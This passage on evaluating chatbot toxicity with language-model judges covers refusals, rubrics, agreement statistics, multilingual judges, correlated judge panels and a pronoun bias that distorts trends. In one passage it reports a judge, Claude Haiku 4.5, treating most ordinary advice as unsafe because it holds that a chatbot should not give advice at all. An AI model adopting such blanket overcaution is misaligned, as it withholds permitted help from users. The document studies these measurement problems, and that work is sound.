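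The parser, the program that extracts the verdicts, has to handle mistakes. Gemini 1.5 Pro sometimes left out a closing bracket, so Biskupski and Kleber made their parser more tolerant. Some models answered "somewhat similar" in a task that permitted only "similar" and "not similar". On the most complicated examples, which recorded jailbreak attempts, several models gave a readable verdict only 74 to 85 percent of the time when asked to reason step by step. A parser that treats every unreadable verdict as "not toxic" would lower the measured toxicity rate without anyone noticing.

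If the judge gives scores, it is best to choose the threshold on a separate set of labeled replies, because choosing it after seeing the results can make a chatbot look better or worse.

Some judges refuse to rate harmful text. In Biskupski and Kleber's tests, Llama 3.3 70B refused most often, and GPT-4o and the Gemini models refused occasionally. The researchers had to leave out three OpenAI reasoning models (o1, o1-mini and o3-mini) because content filters blocked so many of their inputs.

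A judge's refusals distort the measured toxicity rate because the judge is more likely to refuse to rate toxic replies. Suppose 50 of 1,000 replies are toxic, a true rate of 5 percent, and the judge refuses to rate 20 replies, 18 of them toxic, but rates the rest correctly. Dropping the refusals gives a measured rate of 32 out of 980, or 3.3 percent. Counting them as harmless gives 3.2 percent, and counting them as toxic gives 5.2 percent. The last figure is close to the true rate here, but it would be far too high if the judge also refused many harmless replies that mention violence. It is safer to send the refused replies to another judge or a person, and to report how many there were.

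### One reply under two rubrics

The verdict can depend on the rubric, the judge's written instructions, even if the judge follows them perfectly. Suppose a user tells a companion chatbot that he has burned dinner again and asks it to make fun of him. The chatbot replies that he could burn water and that anyone who eats at his place must have a death wish.

One rubric tells the judge to flag any reply that mocks, insults or belittles the user, whatever the user asked for. The judge flags this reply because it mocks him. Another rubric tells the judge to flag a reply if a reasonable person in the user's position would feel attacked, but to allow teasing that the user invited. Under this rubric, the judge passes the reply because the user invited the jokes and they are only about his cooking.

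The first rubric might suit a homework helper for children, and the second an app for adults who enjoy banter. If 2 percent of a chatbot's replies are teasing of this kind, the two rubrics produce toxicity rates 2 percentage points apart. The second rubric works only if the judge's prompt includes the user's message. Without that message, the reply looks like an unprovoked insult, and the judge will probably flag it.

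### Trained safety classifiers

Some developers offer language models trained specifically to classify text as safe or unsafe, such as Llama Guard, ShieldGemma and IBM's Granite Guardian. These models are more flexible than Perspective because the prompt can include a policy describing what to flag, but their training still ties them to particular categories of harm.

Biskupski and Kleber compared Llama Guard 3, Granite 3 Guardian and two sizes of ShieldGemma with Qwen2.5 7B, a general model about the same size as the smaller ones. They gave every model the study's definitions of six kinds of undesired content, including incitement to harm, illegal activity and damage to a brand's reputation. On average, every safety classifier did worse than Qwen, and ShieldGemma did little better than random guessing. Granite Guardian came closest and beat Qwen in four of the six categories. GPT-4o was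 the best judge overall, with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.96. It also explained its verdicts, which the safety classifiers did not, and the researchers rated up to 98 percent of its explanations as high quality.

This is weak evidence about toxicity, because none of the six categories was specifically about insults or hate, some had only a few dozen examples, and one person labeled them all. The results suggest that safety classifiers adapt poorly to definitions they were not trained on. They may still do well on their own categories, so a tester using one should check that its categories match the study's definition. Most of the models compared, both general and specialized, date from 2024, so a tester considering a newer safety classifier should repeat the comparison on labeled replies from the chatbot being tested.

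### Comparing 120 judge designs

Vaugrante and Hagendorff measured how much the design of a judge affects its scores. They combined ten recent models, three prompts and four scales into 120 judges, and had each one rate 521 sentences for toxicity. Grok 4.1 had written the sentences, and 15 people had rated each one from 1 to 7. The basic prompt contained only the task and the scale. The short prompt added more instructions and three examples. The long prompt added descriptions for points along the scale, a reasoning procedure and more examples.

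The researchers converted all scores to the 1-to-7 scale and calculated two kinds of error. A judge's bias is its average score minus the average human score. Scores that are too high offset scores that are too low, so a judge can have no bias and still be wrong about every sentence. The error per sentence is the size of each mistake, regardless of direction, so mistakes don't cancel out. The table gives the average size of both, in points.

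| Scored by | Bias | Error per sentence |
|---|---|---|
| All 120 judges | 0.16 | 0.61 |
| Judges with the basic prompt | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| Judges with the short prompt | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| Judges with the long prompt | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| Judges with a 1 to 7 scale | 0.13 | 0.61 |
| Judges with a −3 to 3 scale | 0.31 | 0.73 |
| Judges with a 0 to 1 scale | 0.10 | 0.56 |
| Judges with a 0 to 100 scale | 0.11 | 0.54 |
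| Perspective | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| Detoxify | 1.03 | 1.31 |

The judges came much closer to the human average than Perspective and Detoxify, which both rated the sentences as less toxic than people did. The judges' advantage was smaller for individual sentences. Perspective's bias was about five times the average judge's, but its error per sentence was only about 1.6 times as large.

The scale from −3 to 3 caused most of the worst results, probably because the judges treated 0 as "neutral". But the midpoint, 0, corresponds to a 4 on the human scale, which the raters' instructions describe as moderately toxic. With the basic prompt and this scale, Claude Sonnet 5 had a bias of 0.76, nearly as large as Perspective's. On the other three scales, Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest average bias of all ten models, at 0.06.

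Longer prompts mostly reduced bias by correcting this misunderstanding. Without the −3 to 3 scale, the average bias was 0.14 with the basic prompt and 0.11 with the long one.

For toxicity, the choice of model is the main source of variation, as Vaugrante and Hagendorff claim, only if the −3 to 3 scale is left out. With all four scales included, changing the scale shifted a judge's bias by 0.19 points on average, while changing either the model or the prompt shifted it by 0.15. Without the −3 to 3 scale, the average shifts were 0.07 for the scale, 0.13 for the prompt and 0.15 for the model. No model was consistently the best. Six models ranked first in at least one of the 12 combinations of prompt and scale, and GLM-5.3 ranked first in four but ninth in two others.

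Even a bias of 0.2 points on a seven-point scale can matter for a toxicity rate. Suppose a reply counts as toxic if it scores 4 or more, and that out of 1,000 replies, 30 have a true score of at least 4 and another 20 have a true score between 3.8 and 4. A judge that adds 0.2 points to every score will count 50 toxic replies instead of 30, raising the measured rate from 3 to 5 percent.

Yes-or-no verdicts can shift similarly without any visible loss of accuracy. In a separate experiment, Vaugrante and Hagendorff had the same models check whether answers to difficult exam questions were correct. Accuracy was about 96 percent with both the basic and the long prompt, but wrong answers that the judge accepted made up 81 percent of the errors with the basic prompt and 52 percent with the long one. A similar change in a toxicity judge would alter how many harmless replies it flags and how many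 toxic ones it misses, and therefore the measured rate. Setting the models to reason less did not affect accuracy, which is useful for testers who want to save money.

### Were the classifiers at a disadvantage?

Part of the gap between the judges and the classifiers comes from how the study converted the classifiers' scores. Perspective and Detoxify return probabilities from 0 to 1, and Vaugrante and Hagendorff stretched these to the 1-to-7 scale, so that 0 became 1 and 1 became 7. Suppose everyone gives a sentence a 3 for severity, but only 20 percent of readers would call it toxic. The correct probability is 0.2, which becomes 2.2 after conversion. The study would count this as an error of 0.8 points, even though the classifier was exactly right about what it was built to predict.

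The judges' prompts, by contrast, specified which scale to use. Some described its lowest point in the same words as the raters' instructions, and the longer ones included example sentences with scores based on human ratings. The researchers point out that the judges were less biased even with the basic prompt, which had no examples. But that prompt still asked for severity, which neither classifier was designed to measure.

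A fairer test would first convert each classifier's scores to the human rating scale. The researchers could have fitted conversion curves for Perspective and Detoxify on the 79 rated sentences set aside as a source of prompt examples, then compared both classifiers with the judges on the other 521. They could also have compared yes-or-no decisions, using a suitable threshold for each system.

The judges would probably still have won, but by a smaller margin. Grok's instructions called for prejudice in polite language as well as open abuse, and one of the examples was the claim that trans people are just confused and need therapy. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective systematically misses implicit hate of this kind, so some of its low scores were probably real mistakes.

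The study also differs considerably from a test of chatbot replies. The judges saw each sentence without a surrounding conversation, so context could neither help nor mislead them. The researchers left out the most toxic sentences to protect the raters, which removed the texts that judges are most likely to refuse to rate. They also chose sentences across a range of toxicity levels, whereas nearly all replies from a typical chatbot are harmless.

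## Checking the judge against people and against other judges

People disagree about what is toxic, so a judge that contradicts a human label isn't necessarily wrong. In the study by Vaugrante and Hagendorff, human raters agreed less about how toxic a sentence was than about how positive or negative it was, but the 120 language-model judges agreed with each other almost perfectly about toxicity. The judges may be more careful than people, or they may all make the same mistakes. To find out, a tester has to decide what makes a verdict right and check the judges against a standard that doesn't come from their own verdicts.

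### Majority labels, kappa and alpha

Researchers usually check a judge against the majority vote of a few human raters, typically three to five per conversation (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023, *DICES Dataset*). With so few raters, the label depends partly on which raters were chosen. If 60 percent of people would call a reply toxic, a majority of three random raters will still call it non-toxic about 35 percent of the time, and a majority of five about 32 percent of the time. A judge that flags this reply would be marked wrong in about a third of tests, even though most people would agree with it.

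The simplest way to compare a judge with these labels is raw agreement, the share of replies on which the two match. It is misleading when few replies are toxic, as in this hypothetical example:

| | Judge: toxic | Judge: not toxic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: toxic | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| People: not toxic | 20 | 940 | 960 |
| Total | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

The judge and the people agree on 950 of the 1,000 replies, or 95 percent. But if the judge had assigned its 30 flags at random, they would still have agreed on about 93.2 percent (0.04 × 0.03 + 0.96 × 0.97). Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance the judge achieves:

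κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here, kappa is (0.95 − 0.932) / (1 − 0.932), or about 0.26. It is low because the judge found only 10 of the 40 toxic replies. A judge that never flagged anything would have 96 percent raw agreement and a kappa of 0.

Kappa also depends on how common toxic replies are. A judge with a recall of 80 percent and a false-positive rate of 4 percent has a kappa of 0.76 if half of the replies are toxic, 0.60 if 5 percent are, and 0.27 if 1 percent are. Two studies can therefore report very different kappas for equally good judges, so it helps to publish the whole table. Even a judge with a high kappa can lead to a wrong conclusion about which chatbot is more toxic, as the next section shows.

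Krippendorff's alpha is a related measure that works with any number of raters and can count a small difference between ratings as less disagreement than a large one. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance-level agreement, and a negative value is worse than chance. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's study, alpha for toxicity was 0.68 among the human raters and 0.96 among the judges. For positive or negative tone, it was 0.86 among the human raters.

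### Whose opinion counts

Suppose a chatbot tells a joke about a small ethnic group, and 100 people rate it. All five raters from that group call it toxic, and so do 30 of the other 95. The majority label is "not toxic", by 65 to 35, but the group's five raters alone would have labeled it "toxic". Under a written policy that prohibits ethnic jokes, the joke is toxic regardless of the vote.

The majority's view is a reasonable guide to how a typical user would react, and a tester can get it from any large pool of raters. But it can hide the reaction of the people a reply is about, who often recognize insults that others miss. Aroyo and colleagues cite research by Goyal and others, in which African American and LGBTQ raters gave significantly different toxicity ratings from raters in neither group. This is a reason to ask the targeted group, but its members may also disagree, and recruiting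 enough of them can be hard. Many toxic replies also insult the user personally rather than target a group.

With a written policy, everyone applies the same test, and people can debate the rule separately from its application. But raters and judges can follow a bad policy perfectly. Most of the studies described so far combine a written definition with a majority vote. This makes sense for a general toxicity rate, but a developer concerned about a particular group should also report that group's ratings.

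Aroyo and colleagues built the DICES dataset to study how such groups differ. It contains conversations of up to five turns in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. In one part of the dataset, 123 Americans all rated the same 350 conversations. The researchers aimed to recruit equal numbers from 12 combinations of age group and race or ethnicity. They later dropped 19 raters for careless work, leaving 104 ratings per conversation. The questions covered hatred, other harmful content, misinformation and political bias, so the ratings cover more than toxicity.

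With this many ratings, a researcher can compare groups, or repeatedly draw five raters at random to see how often the majority label changes. Which groups agreed most depended on the measure. On a standard measure of inter-rater reliability, Latino raters agreed with each other significantly more than other groups did. On the share of raters who chose the most popular answer, White raters agreed significantly more and multiracial raters significantly less. These measures don't show which groups find more conversations unsafe, because a group can also agree that a conversation is safe.

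### Models that estimate a group's view

A tester who can't recruit enough members of a group could ask a language model to estimate the group's view. Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, argue that this can be more accurate than asking a few members. They used 120 online comments, each rated by at least 50 members of the group in question (women, men or non-binary people), and took the share of them who found a comment toxic as the correct answer. They asked models to estimate this share. For women, a single model's estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's votes.

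This is an easier standard to meet than it may seem, because a few yes-or-no votes give a poor estimate of a percentage. If 70 percent of women find a comment toxic, one random woman's vote has an expected squared error of 0.21 (0.7 × 0.3), and the average of five votes has one of about 0.04. A model that guesses 50 percent is off by 20 points, which is also a squared error of 0.04.

More votes keep improving the human average, but asking the model again helps little. Amin and colleagues write the expected squared error of the average of k estimates as:

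error = bias² + γV + (1 − γ)V / k

Here, V is how much individual estimates vary around their average, and γ is the correlation between their errors. Only the last term shrinks as k grows. A model's estimates vary little, so it is a good choice when the budget covers only a few labels. But asking it more times doesn't reduce its bias.

People who estimated a group's view, instead of giving their own, did worse than the models and tended to underestimate how many members would find a comment toxic. But the models' errors grew as the group became more specific, and were generally larger for smaller racial groups. People were better than most models at predicting which comments men and non-binary people would rate differently. Letting a model reason before answering could make its estimates worse, because it tended to apply its own rule instead of estimating the group's opinion. Amin and colleagues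 accept that some decisions need the affected people to take part, even if a model's estimate is more accurate.

These results support using models to fill gaps in human ratings, but people are still needed to check a judge. The researchers could verify the estimates' accuracy only because they had at least 50 human votes for every comment. Anyone working with a different group or a new kind of chatbot reply would need new votes to know whether the result still held.

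### Why agreement isn't enough

Measurement theory, which comes mainly from the social sciences, separates reliability from validity. A measure is reliable if it gives similar results under similar conditions, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021) brought this distinction to machine learning, along with several ways to test validity. A valid measure of toxicity should cover polite contempt as well as swearing. It should not score a reply higher just for mentioning a minority, and its scores should help predict things like which conversations users report. Agreement with human labels is only one piece of evidence for validity, and it is weak evidence if the labels have the same gaps as the judge.

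Wallach and colleagues argue in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* that researchers should define a broad concept explicitly before building a test for it. Otherwise, it's hard to tell whether two people who disagree about a score define toxicity differently or only disagree about how well the judge works.

Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, shows that scores can be reliable without being valid. The study used 1,600 news summaries that three experts and five crowdworkers had scored separately for qualities such as coherence and relevance. A 32-billion-parameter judge's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.55 on average, but with the crowdworkers' at only 0.04. Each crowdworker's scores still correlated at more than 0.6 with the average of the other four, so the group was reliable by the usual standards.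 But the crowdworkers' scores depended on which article a summary came from and hardly at all on which system had written it, and the experts' scores predicted the crowdworkers' no better than the judge's did.

This study is about summaries, and its experts could see each other's scores before a second round of rating, which probably increased their agreement. But toxicity ratings could have the same problem if raters reacted mainly to unpleasant topics. Their ratings might agree yet reveal little about whether the chatbot had been abusive. A claim that a judge "agrees with humans" is therefore incomplete without details of who the humans were and what they were asked.

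### Judges in other languages

A judge that matches people in English may not match them in other languages. *RTP-LX* (de Wynter, Watts and colleagues, 2024) tested this with toxic prompts and outputs in 28 languages, labeled by people. According to *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (2024), the benchmark has about 1,000 prompts, some professionally translated from English and others written to draw out toxicity specific to a culture. Translation alone would miss insults that have no English equivalent.

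de Wynter and colleagues had ten language models rate the texts. Most had acceptable accuracy but low agreement with people about the overall toxicity of a prompt, and they struggled with subtle harm that depends on context, such as microaggressions. Accuracy can look good in such a test for the same reason that 95 percent agreement did in the kappa example. If nearly all the texts are toxic, a model that calls everything toxic will usually be right.

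More recent results look better, but they measure safety in general. In *IndicSafeEval* (2026), native speakers applied the judge's written policy to chatbot replies. Their agreement with the judge on whether replies were safe or unsafe, measured by kappa, was 0.84 in Hindi and Bengali and 0.81 in Marathi. These high figures show that the judge applied the policy much as people did, but not that the policy covers what Hindi speakers find abusive.

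*Lingua-SafetyBench* (2026), a test of models that process both images and text, reports that GPT-5, as the judge, had an average raw agreement with people of 93.4 percent across ten languages. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing the share of replies that were unsafe. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026), which tested whether models comply with requests for misinformation, judges typically agreed with people more than 85 percent of the time, but notably less often in Igbo, a Nigerian language.

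Few studies check their judge against people or other judges. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found 650 papers on language-model judges in a large archive of language-technology research. Only 33 used a judge to evaluate text in several languages or in a language with little training data, and four of those were about safety or toxicity. Most relied on a single judge. Testers have the strongest incentive to use a judge where human raters are scarce, but that is also where the judge is most likely to be poor and testers are least able to notice.

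### Consistency without human labels

Testers can check a judge without human labels by seeing whether it gives the same verdict after a translation or paraphrase, or whether it agrees with other judges. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) did both in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*. They had GPT-4o mini respond to 300 requests for advice or decisions in areas such as finance, and to 56 requests involving violence, crime and other obvious harm, then translated everything into five languages. Six judges answered six yes-or-no questions about each reply: whether it refused, was safe, was helpful, explained itself, included warnings and took account of the user's culture.

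The table shows how well the six judges agreed on whether a reply was safe. It leaves out French and Farsi, since the published figures for advice are identical in those two languages, probably because of a copying error.

| Language | Advice, raw agreement | Advice, alpha | Violence, raw agreement | Violence, alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 74% | −0.04 | 92% | 0.60 |
| Arabic | 79% | −0.01 | 91% | 0.60 |
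| Hindi | 75% | −0.03 | 90% | 0.48 |
| Telugu | 78% | −0.04 | 90% | 0.42 |

The judges agreed moderately well on violence, though less so in Hindi and Telugu, but no better than chance on advice in any language. Much of the disagreement on advice probably comes from one judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, which rated most of the advice unsafe on the grounds that it is unsafe for a chatbot to give such advice at all. Reading the replies more carefully would not resolve this difference in standards.

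Agreement also varied by question. On the replies about violence, alpha was around 0.9 for whether the chatbot had refused, which is usually obvious from the text, and close to 0 for cultural sensitivity. Toxicity judges may likewise agree well about open threats and poorly about condescension, but the study didn't test this.

Consistency can also be a sign of a useless judge. GPT-4o mini, judging replies it had written itself, gave every piece of advice the same safety verdict in all six languages, evidently "safe", so its verdicts were no help in telling which replies were safer. Gemini 2.5 Flash, by contrast, called one reply safe in English but unsafe in Hindi because it lacked warnings. At least one of those verdicts must be wrong, and a tester can see this without any human label.

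*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool, built at the research organization RAND, that automates many such checks. The tool has a language model alter replies from an existing test. Some changes, such as a paraphrase, a longer version or extra blank lines, should not affect the judge's verdict, while others, such as making a harmless reply break the rules, should reverse it. The tool also submits the same reply to the judge several times to see whether the verdict changes.

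The researchers tested four judges on four benchmarks, including two on harmful requests and one on student essays. No judge was reliable on all four benchmarks. On two of the three benchmarks with layout tests, the judges did worst on average when only the layout had changed. But most of these tests used just ten items. A judge that passes nine of ten could have a true pass rate from about 55 to nearly 100 percent, so the results are more useful for identifying kinds of failure than for ranking judges.

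Tests that alter a reply so that the verdict should reverse come closest to replacing human labels, because the correct verdict is known in advance, provided the altered reply really breaks the rules. On the fourth benchmark, which records how AI agents respond to harmful tasks, people had to correct 14 of the 16 transcripts that were supposed to contain a violation, mainly because safety training kept the model that generated them from writing them properly. After the corrections, Claude Opus 4.5 recognized 11 of the 16 violations, and the other three judges recognized 14 each.

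A newer judge isn't necessarily better, either. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) compared successive sizes of one model family and successive releases of another, mostly on choosing the better of two answers. Only two of the 18 upgrades brought a statistically reliable improvement, both from the smallest model to the next size up. A tester who switches judges has to rescore the old replies whether or not the new judge is better, as with the move away from Perspective.

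### How much a panel of judges adds

Several judges voting together should be more reliable than one, provided that they make different mistakes. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 replies, of which 30 are toxic and another 20 quote a slur to condemn it. If nine judges all recognize the toxic replies but mistake the quotations for abuse, each will flag the same 50 replies. They will agree perfectly, with a kappa of 1, but their vote will put the toxicity rate at 5 percent instead of 3.

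Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how often real judges share their mistakes. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The study used 1,000 sentence pairs, each with labels from 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent votes that k judges are worth:

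effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)

For nine judges, this gives about 2.2. Even an unlimited number of judges with the same correlation would be worth only about 2.6.

The panel's majority verdict was right 72.0 percent of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right about 94 percent of the time. All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, when fewer than one would be expected by chance. They all gave the same answer on 319 pairs, and 29 of those answers were wrong. A tester who skipped human review whenever the judges agreed would have missed all 29 errors. More sophisticated voting methods recovered at most 11 percent of the lost accuracy.

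The best single judge was about as accurate as the panel on these pairs, at 71.8 percent, and clearly more accurate on two other datasets. But a tester needs human labels to know which judge is best. Without labels, a panel is still a better choice than a judge picked at random, because the average judge was right only 67.5 percent of the time. People also disagreed about many of the sentence pairs, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings.

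Asking the same model several times adds even less. On a set of deliberately misleading comparisons, Yang, Hou and Yang found error correlations between repeated votes of 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax models. A formula that assumed independent votes typically missed the panels' actual accuracy by 8 to 9 percentage points, while one that allowed for correlation missed by less than 1. They also note that going from one vote to five raised the smallest Qwen3 model's accuracy only from 46.3 to 48.2 percent. This is weaker evidence, because the model was wrong more often than right, and five independent votes would have lowered its accuracy to about 43 percent.

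Panels seem to help with toxicity scores. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that combining three judges based on different models reduced the average deviation from human scores by 35 percent. This doesn't contradict Kohli's result. Some models tend to score too high and others too low, so averaging their scores cancels part of the bias. Averaging can't remove a bias that all three share, and only human labels can show whether there is one.

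### How often researchers check their judges

*What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) used language models to extract information from 3,334 papers on language generation, published between 2020 and 2025. Of these, 679 used a language model as a judge, and 254 of those 679 (37.4 percent) compared the judge with human ratings. Vaugrante and Hagendorff misstate this result when they write that fewer than 8 percent of studies that use a language-model judge validate it against people. The 254 papers are 7.6 percent of all 3,334, including those that used no judge. The mistake is easy to make because the paper's summary gives the figure only as "fewer than 8% of papers".

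Even by the correct figure, more than 60 percent of the papers with a judge reported no such comparison. The number of these papers is also growing, since the share of papers using a judge rose from under 1 percent before 2023 to 46 percent in 2025, when only 16 percent of all papers validated one. The figures cover language generation in general, so the proportion for toxicity studies could be higher or lower.

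Cost explains only part of this, because 179 of the papers that didn't compare their judge with people had collected human ratings anyway. In about three quarters of those 179, people and the judge had rated at least one of the same qualities, so the researchers could probably have made the comparison without collecting new labels.

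## Judge errors that vary with wording, chatbot and test

A judge can agree with people on 97 percent of replies and still be wrong about which of two chatbots is more toxic. Suppose 2 percent of each chatbot's replies are toxic, and the judge catches 90 percent of them. It also wrongly flags 1 percent of the first chatbot's harmless replies and 4 percent of the second's, perhaps because the second teases its users more. Per 1,000 replies, the judge flags 18 toxic ones from each chatbot, plus about 10 harmless ones from the first and 39 from the second. The measured rates are 2.8 and 5.7 percent, so the second chatbot looks twice as toxic even though the true rates are equal.

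### Errors that shrink a difference and errors that create one

The measured rate depends on the true rate and the judge's two error rates:

measured rate = false-positive rate + (recall − false-positive rate) × true rate

If the judge has the same recall and false-positive rate for two chatbots, the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by (recall − false-positive rate). With a recall of 90 percent and a false-positive rate of 4 percent, a true difference of 1 percentage point is measured as 0.86 points. Such errors shrink a difference, but they can't reverse it as long as the judge flags toxic replies more often than harmless ones, and they can't create one between equally toxic chatbots. They distort ratios more. True rates of 2 and 3 percent are measured as 5.7 and 6.6 percent, so a chatbot that is 50 percent more toxic looks only 15 percent more toxic.

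This protection disappears if the error rates differ between the chatbots. In the opening example, the first chatbot would still look less toxic than the second if its true rate were 5 percent instead of 2. Differences in the false-positive rate distort the comparison more than differences in recall, because nearly all replies are harmless. At a true rate of 2 percent, a gap of 3 points in the false-positive rate moves the measured rate by 2.9 points, while the same gap in recall moves it by 0.06 points.

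The same reasoning applies to any comparison, such as between topics, between early and late turns of a conversation, or between a chatbot before and after retraining. Yue and Vance prove it for trends. They split the gap between a judge's trend and the human one into three parts: uniform errors, which only shrink the trend, changes in the false-positive rate along the trend, and changes in the share of toxic comments the judge catches. Only the last two can create or reverse a trend. In their example, 10 percent of comments are toxic at every depth of a discussion. A judge finds 80 percent of the toxic comments, but its false-positive rate starts at 5 percent and grows by one percentage point with each level of replies. Measured toxicity therefore rises by 0.9 percentage points per level, although the judge's kappa is a respectable 0.58.

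### Toxicity that seemed to rise with every reply

Yue and Vance found this kind of error in 1.25 million comments on news articles. Most comments had four human raters, and a comment counted as toxic if at least half of its raters said it was. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 answered the same question as the raters. The table shows how often each labeler flagged harmless comments with and without second-person words such as "you" and "your". The last column shows how the share of flagged comments changed with each level of reply depth (a reply to a reply is one level deeper than the first reply).

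| Labeler | Harmless comments flagged, no "you" | Harmless comments flagged, four or more | Change per reply level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of raters | – | – | −0.12 points |
| One human rater | 5.9% | 10.0% | −0.08 points |
| Detoxify | 2.6% | 8.4% | +0.01 points |
| Claude Haiku | 12.1% | 50.9% | +0.93 points |
| Claude Sonnet (5% sample) | 16.5% | 51.5% | +1.24 points |

The raters' labels show toxicity falling slightly as a chain of replies gets longer, but Haiku's show it rising by 4.7 points between the first comment and the fifth level of replies, in a collection where only 7.6 percent of comments are toxic. The difference comes from second-person words such as "you", which are more common deep in a discussion because people there are usually talking to each other. Only 23 percent of harmless opening comments contain one, compared with 61 percent of harmless comments six or more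 levels down. Among comments with the same number of second-person words, Haiku's trend was practically the same as the raters'.

Haiku may have flagged some real rudeness that the raters missed, but that doesn't explain the rise in its flag rate. No rater marked "Clearly, you ate lead paint chips as a child" as toxic, and many readers would side with Haiku, which flagged it. But Haiku also flagged "I recommend you also read this awesome article". Among comments that no rater found toxic or insulting, its flag rate still rose from 8.3 percent for those without second-person words to 42.9 percent for those with four or more. A separate group of raters, who saw the comment being answered, also found a slight fall with depth.

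To test whether the word "you" itself caused the false rise, Yue and Vance replaced it with "they" or "them" in all 24,116 second-person comments in a 5 percent sample and had the models label them again. This removed 67 percent of Haiku's false rise and 73 percent of Sonnet's. The opposite change, from "they" to "you", raised Haiku's flag rate on harmless deep replies from 9.8 to 14.6 percent. Fluent paraphrases gave similar results, so awkward grammar in the edited comments wasn't the cause. Haiku flagged 26.7 percent of the paraphrases that kept "you" and 18.1 percent of those in the third person. However, no person rated the edited comments, and an insult may really be milder when it is about someone else.

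Showing Haiku the previous comment increased its false rise among replies from 1.29 to 1.59 points per level and the share of replies it flagged from 22 to 31 percent, even though the context should have helped it see that "you" was just part of a reply. Human raters who saw the previous comment called fewer replies toxic, 1.2 percent of one set compared with 7.2 percent for the original raters. With the context shown, rewriting the pronouns in both comments removed only a quarter of Haiku's false rise, so it was reacting to more than the word "you".

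Most attempts to improve the prompt made the results worse. In the table, the false rise is how much Haiku's trend exceeds the human trend.

| Haiku's prompt | Kappa with human labels | False rise per level |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.25 | 1.24 points |
| With eight labeled examples | 0.27 | 1.53 points |
| With sixteen labeled examples | 0.24 | 1.58 points |
| With a note that addressing someone isn't in itself toxic | 0.25 | 1.50 points |
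| With extended reasoning | 0.23 | 2.07 points |

A tester choosing by kappa would have picked the prompt with eight examples, even though it had a larger false rise than the original prompt. Having Haiku rate comments from 0 to 100, and flagging only as many as the raters did, helped more, reducing the false rise to 0.39 points.

All seven language models in the study, not just Claude, showed this bias. At the raters' flag rate, each flagged harmless comments with four or more second-person words at least three times as often as those with none. The bias distorted the trend in four of the five open models, adding a false rise of about 0.2 points per level. The fifth, Google's Gemma 3 27B, had no false rise, probably because its other errors offset the effect.

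### Why a high kappa is not enough

Kappa depends on how many errors a judge makes, regardless of which replies it gets wrong. Suppose two chatbots each give 10,000 replies, and 300 of the first chatbot's replies and 260 of the second's are toxic. The judge misses 30 of the first chatbot's toxic replies and wrongly flags 30 harmless ones from the second. It therefore counts 270 toxic replies from the first and 290 from the second, and wrongly ranks the second as more toxic, but its kappa over all 20,000 replies is 0.94.

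Yue and Vance calculated how much these errors could change the trend in the news comments. With a judge that has a kappa of 0.9 and flags as many comments as the raters do, the measured trend could be anywhere from a fall of 1.30 points per level to a rise of 1.65. Such a judge would wrongly flag about 8,800 comments and miss about as many. The trend rises if the false alarms are all deep in discussions and the missed comments are all near the top, and it falls if the reverse is true.

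These limits describe the worst case, and real judges' errors aren't arranged to mislead. In six of the study's seven datasets, labelers with a higher kappa tended to distort the depth trend less, and no labeler with a kappa of at least 0.6 reversed the direction of a trend. A low kappa is therefore still a warning, but kappa is a poor way to choose between similar candidates. When the seven language models were adjusted to flag as many comments as the raters did, the two Claude models had the highest kappa but also the largest false rise.

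Correcting for the judge's average error rates can also make results worse. The usual correction divides a measured trend by (recall − false-positive rate), which reverses the shrinking but also magnifies anything else that contributed to the trend. It turned Haiku's rise of 0.93 points per level into 2.02. In the opening example, the judge's false-positive rate averages 2.5 percent across the two chatbots. Correcting both with that average gives rates of 0.3 and 3.7 percent, which are further apart than before. Using the judge's false-positive rate for each chatbot gives the correct rate of 2 percent for both.

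Yue and Vance therefore recommend choosing the human-labeled sample to suit the comparison. People should label comments from every depth when the tester is measuring a trend over reply depth, and replies from both chatbots when the tester is comparing two. The tester can then check whether, among replies that people consider harmless, the judge flags one chatbot's more often. Yue and Vance call this check a placebo statistic because there should be no difference. In the news comments, Haiku's flags on harmless comments rose by 1.02 points per level of depth, compared with 0.01 for a single human rater. Yue and Vance also recommend reporting the trend estimated from human labels instead of the judge's, and offer a sampling method, Threadsafe, for choosing which comments people should label.

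### What went wrong in chatbot conversations

The bias against "you" did not appear in conversations between people and chatbots. Yue and Vance tested for it on the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue dataset, in which people labeled every turn, by both paid workers and chatbots, as safe or unsafe. Haiku flagged safe turns with a second-person word about as often as those without one. At every point in the conversation, between 56 and 75 percent of safe turns address the other party, so "you" is common throughout and gives little indication of how far the conversation has gone.

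Haiku still got the trends wrong. The table shows how the share of unsafe turns changed over a conversation, and the ratio of the probability of an unsafe turn after an unsafe one to the probability after a safe one. A ratio above 1 means unsafe turns tend to follow each other.

| Labels | Change per turn | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| People | +1.02 points | 1.21 |
| Haiku, asked whether the turn is toxic | −0.02 points | 0.52 |
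| Haiku, shown the previous turn and asked whether the new one is unsafe | +0.52 points | 0.86 |

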